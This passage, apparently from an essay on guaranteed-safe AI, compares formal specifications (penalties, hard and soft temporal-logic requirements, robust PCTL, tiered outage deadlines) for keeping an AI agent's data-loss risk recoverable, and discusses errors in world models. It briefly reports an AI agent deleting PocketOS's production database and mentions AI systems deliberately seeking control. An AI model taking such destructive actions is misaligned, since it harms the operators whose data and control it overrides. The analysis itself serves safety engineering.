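Alternatively, each outcome can be given a penalty, and the expected total minimized. If a repaired violation has a penalty of 1 and a permanent loss has a penalty of 1,000, the three policies have expected penalties of 0.01, 10 and 0.05. This ranks policy 1 first, policy 3 second and policy 2 third, so it also distinguishes the two policies that the deadline template ranks equally.

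Policy 2 would rank above policy 3 if a permanent loss were weighted less than five times as heavily as a repaired violation. Using costs also means that enough convenience can offset any loss. Even at 1,000 to 1, a policy that loses the data in one run in 2,000 has a lower expected cost than one with a short, repaired outage in every run. The limit on L would rule out the first policy however convenient it was. Limits don't distinguish between policies that meet them, so a designer can apply the limits first and then use costs to choose among the remaining policies.

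Penalties can also increase with the length of an outage, so that a slightly late repair is only slightly worse than one made on time. However, Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded measures because a specification should be fully satisfiable, which reduces the pressure to keep optimizing. The penalty therefore needs a cap. If each step adds 1 and the cap is 1,000, an outage of 1,000 steps receives the same penalty as losing the data permanently.

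### Hard and soft requirements

A designer can avoid numerical weights by dividing the specification into hard requirements, which the system must satisfy, and soft ones, which it should satisfy as well as it can. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, build controllers from such specifications. In their example, a robot guide must keep visiting a museum's special exhibition and should never enter the staff office, but the key to the exhibition is in the office. The best controller enters the office once to get the key, then stays out.

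Their method grades a soft "always φ" requirement by which of Gφ, FGφ and GFφ hold on all runs. This gives four grades, similar to the five values of robust LTL but with the lowest two combined. If G¬L is hard and Gφ is soft, policy 2 is unacceptable, and policies 1 and 3 share the second-best grade. The designer does not have to specify a deadline, cost or probability.

The drawback is that a hard requirement has to hold in every run. If the environment can force the database into L, however unlikely that is, no controller satisfies G¬L and the method can't produce one. With a probability limit, the designer could still choose the controller with the lowest risk.

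Designers with several soft requirements must also decide how to prioritize them. Suppose the robot should never enter an occupied passage and never enter the library, but has to use one of them to get around. By default, Dimitrova and colleagues rank a robot that sometimes breaks each rule above one that always keeps the first but permanently abandons the second. Comparing grades in the opposite order reverses this ranking, and they say the better order usually depends on the application.

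Robust PCTL, Zimmermann's extension of PCTL, combines the graded truth values of robust LTL with probabilities. Each truth value has four digits, which show whether Gφ, FGφ, GFφ and Fφ, respectively, hold with at least a chosen probability.

| Required probability | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0111 | 0001 | 0111 |
| 0.98 | 1111 | 1111 | 0111 |

At a threshold of 0.995, the grades distinguish permanent loss from repaired violations without a deadline or a label for L. At 0.98, policy 2 gets the top grade and beats policy 3, because the same tolerance applies to both short outages and permanent losses. A designer who wants to tolerate outages more than losses therefore still needs two thresholds. Zimmermann proves that checking a system against robust PCTL takes polynomial time, as it does for ordinary PCTL.

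### The cliff at step k + 1

The two-clause specification also has problems. Suppose a fourth policy violates φ in 1% of runs and always repairs the violation at step k + 1. The deadline template gives this policy the same probability as policy 2, 0.99, although the fourth policy never loses data. The limit on L separates these two policies, but it does not separate a repair at step k + 1 from a permanent outage in state C. Once the deadline has passed, neither clause gives the agent a reason to correct the setting.

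Several deadlines can replace the single cliff with smaller steps. In other industries, regulators can set a "societal risk curve", which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as a limit on how often events of each size may occur. For outages, size can mean duration:

| Outage | Maximum share of runs |
|---|---|
| longer than 1 step | 5% |
| longer than 10 steps | 1% |
| longer than 100 steps | 0.1% |
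| permanent (the run enters L) | 0.001% |

A repair at step 11 then misses the 10-step deadline but can still meet the 100-step one, so the agent has a reason to continue. One counter can track all the deadlines, but it has to count to 101, which can multiply the number of states in the model by about 100.

Like the deadline template alone, the two clauses allow a service that fails every second step. A limit on the share of time that φ is false would exclude such a service. The framework permits this share as a measure because it always lies between 0 and 1, but not total downtime, which can grow without limit over an endless run.

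All these numbers depend on how much risk someone is willing to accept. At 10,000 runs a year, a 0.001% limit allows about a 10% chance of losing the data each year, which a small shop might accept but a hospital might not. The choice of k also affects who is harmed by an outage, since a delay the operator barely notices may be serious for a customer. Even L is partly a choice, because it depends on whether restoring an old copy counts as recovery.

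Dalrymple and colleagues write that collective deliberation should ideally determine the acceptable risks. Ammann lists this as an open problem and calls for research on how people affected by a system can deliberate about its specification and how to combine their preferences when they disagree. A single limit on Gφ would hide much of this disagreement, because people who accept the same number of violations may have very different views about permanent loss.

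### When the world model is wrong about irreversibility

A proof about recovery can be only as accurate as the world model. Suppose the modeller leaves out L, forgetting that the backup can expire. The verifier then correctly proves that the data are never lost in this model. A policy that deletes and restores the data 100 times in each run would pass the first clause. If every deletion in the real system carries the 1.6% risk from the earlier example, 81% of runs would end in permanent loss.

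If the model omits a repair path, such as Railway's disaster backups in the PocketOS incident, the opposite error occurs and a recoverable deletion appears permanent. The verifier might then reject an acceptable policy. This error is usually less harmful, unless it persuades people to stop trying to recover the data.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model that covers every relevant effect and, where feasible, overapproximates them, so that it contains everything that could happen and possibly more. Overapproximation is sound for G¬L, since extra transitions can only add ways into L. It is not sound for the reset property, AG EFφ, because an extra transition can also give the model a way back to φ that the real system lacks.

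This can happen when a modeller simplifies, for example by combining B and L into one state, "data deleted", with every transition that either of them has. Because B can lead to N, the combined state can too, and the model appears to show that deleted data are always recoverable. A designer who wants to prove that recovery is possible should therefore overestimate the ways to cause damage and underestimate the ways to repair it.

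Some applications are much harder to model correctly than others. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, a team used AI agents to prove that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. The proof includes 5.3 million lines that check the code against a formal model of the processor. This is strong evidence that AI can reduce the work of verification. But the team only had to model a processor with a fixed set of instructions, and a proof based on that model can't show whether a backup on another company's servers still works.

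### Can the model be accurate enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately, even in principle. They give three replies.

One suggestion is that the model should include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model, then the policy satisfies it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is about 90%, which is useful for some purposes but far too weak to support a limit of 0.001% on L.

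Estimating ε is also hard for an irreversible failure, because people can't collect much data on events in which a company loses its database. Some errors also affect every step of a run, rather than adding a small, separate risk at each one. For example, a backup that failed silently last month is useless at every step. If the chance of this is 1%, and the agent needs the backup in 1% of runs, then 0.01% of runs end in permanent loss, which is ten times the limit, even if everything else in the model is correct.

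Another reply is that the most worrying AI systems are those that could carry out complicated plans reliably, and if an AI can predict the world well enough to do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument is plausible for deliberate attempts to take control, but much less so for accidents. For example, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database didn't need an accurate model of the company's backups to delete it.

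The last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three replies for recovery. An explicit model of the database must contain the transition from B to N, so a reviewer can ask what evidence supports it and request a trial restore. Discovering an error in the model during deployment may be too late, because the first observation that contradicts the model could be a failed restore.
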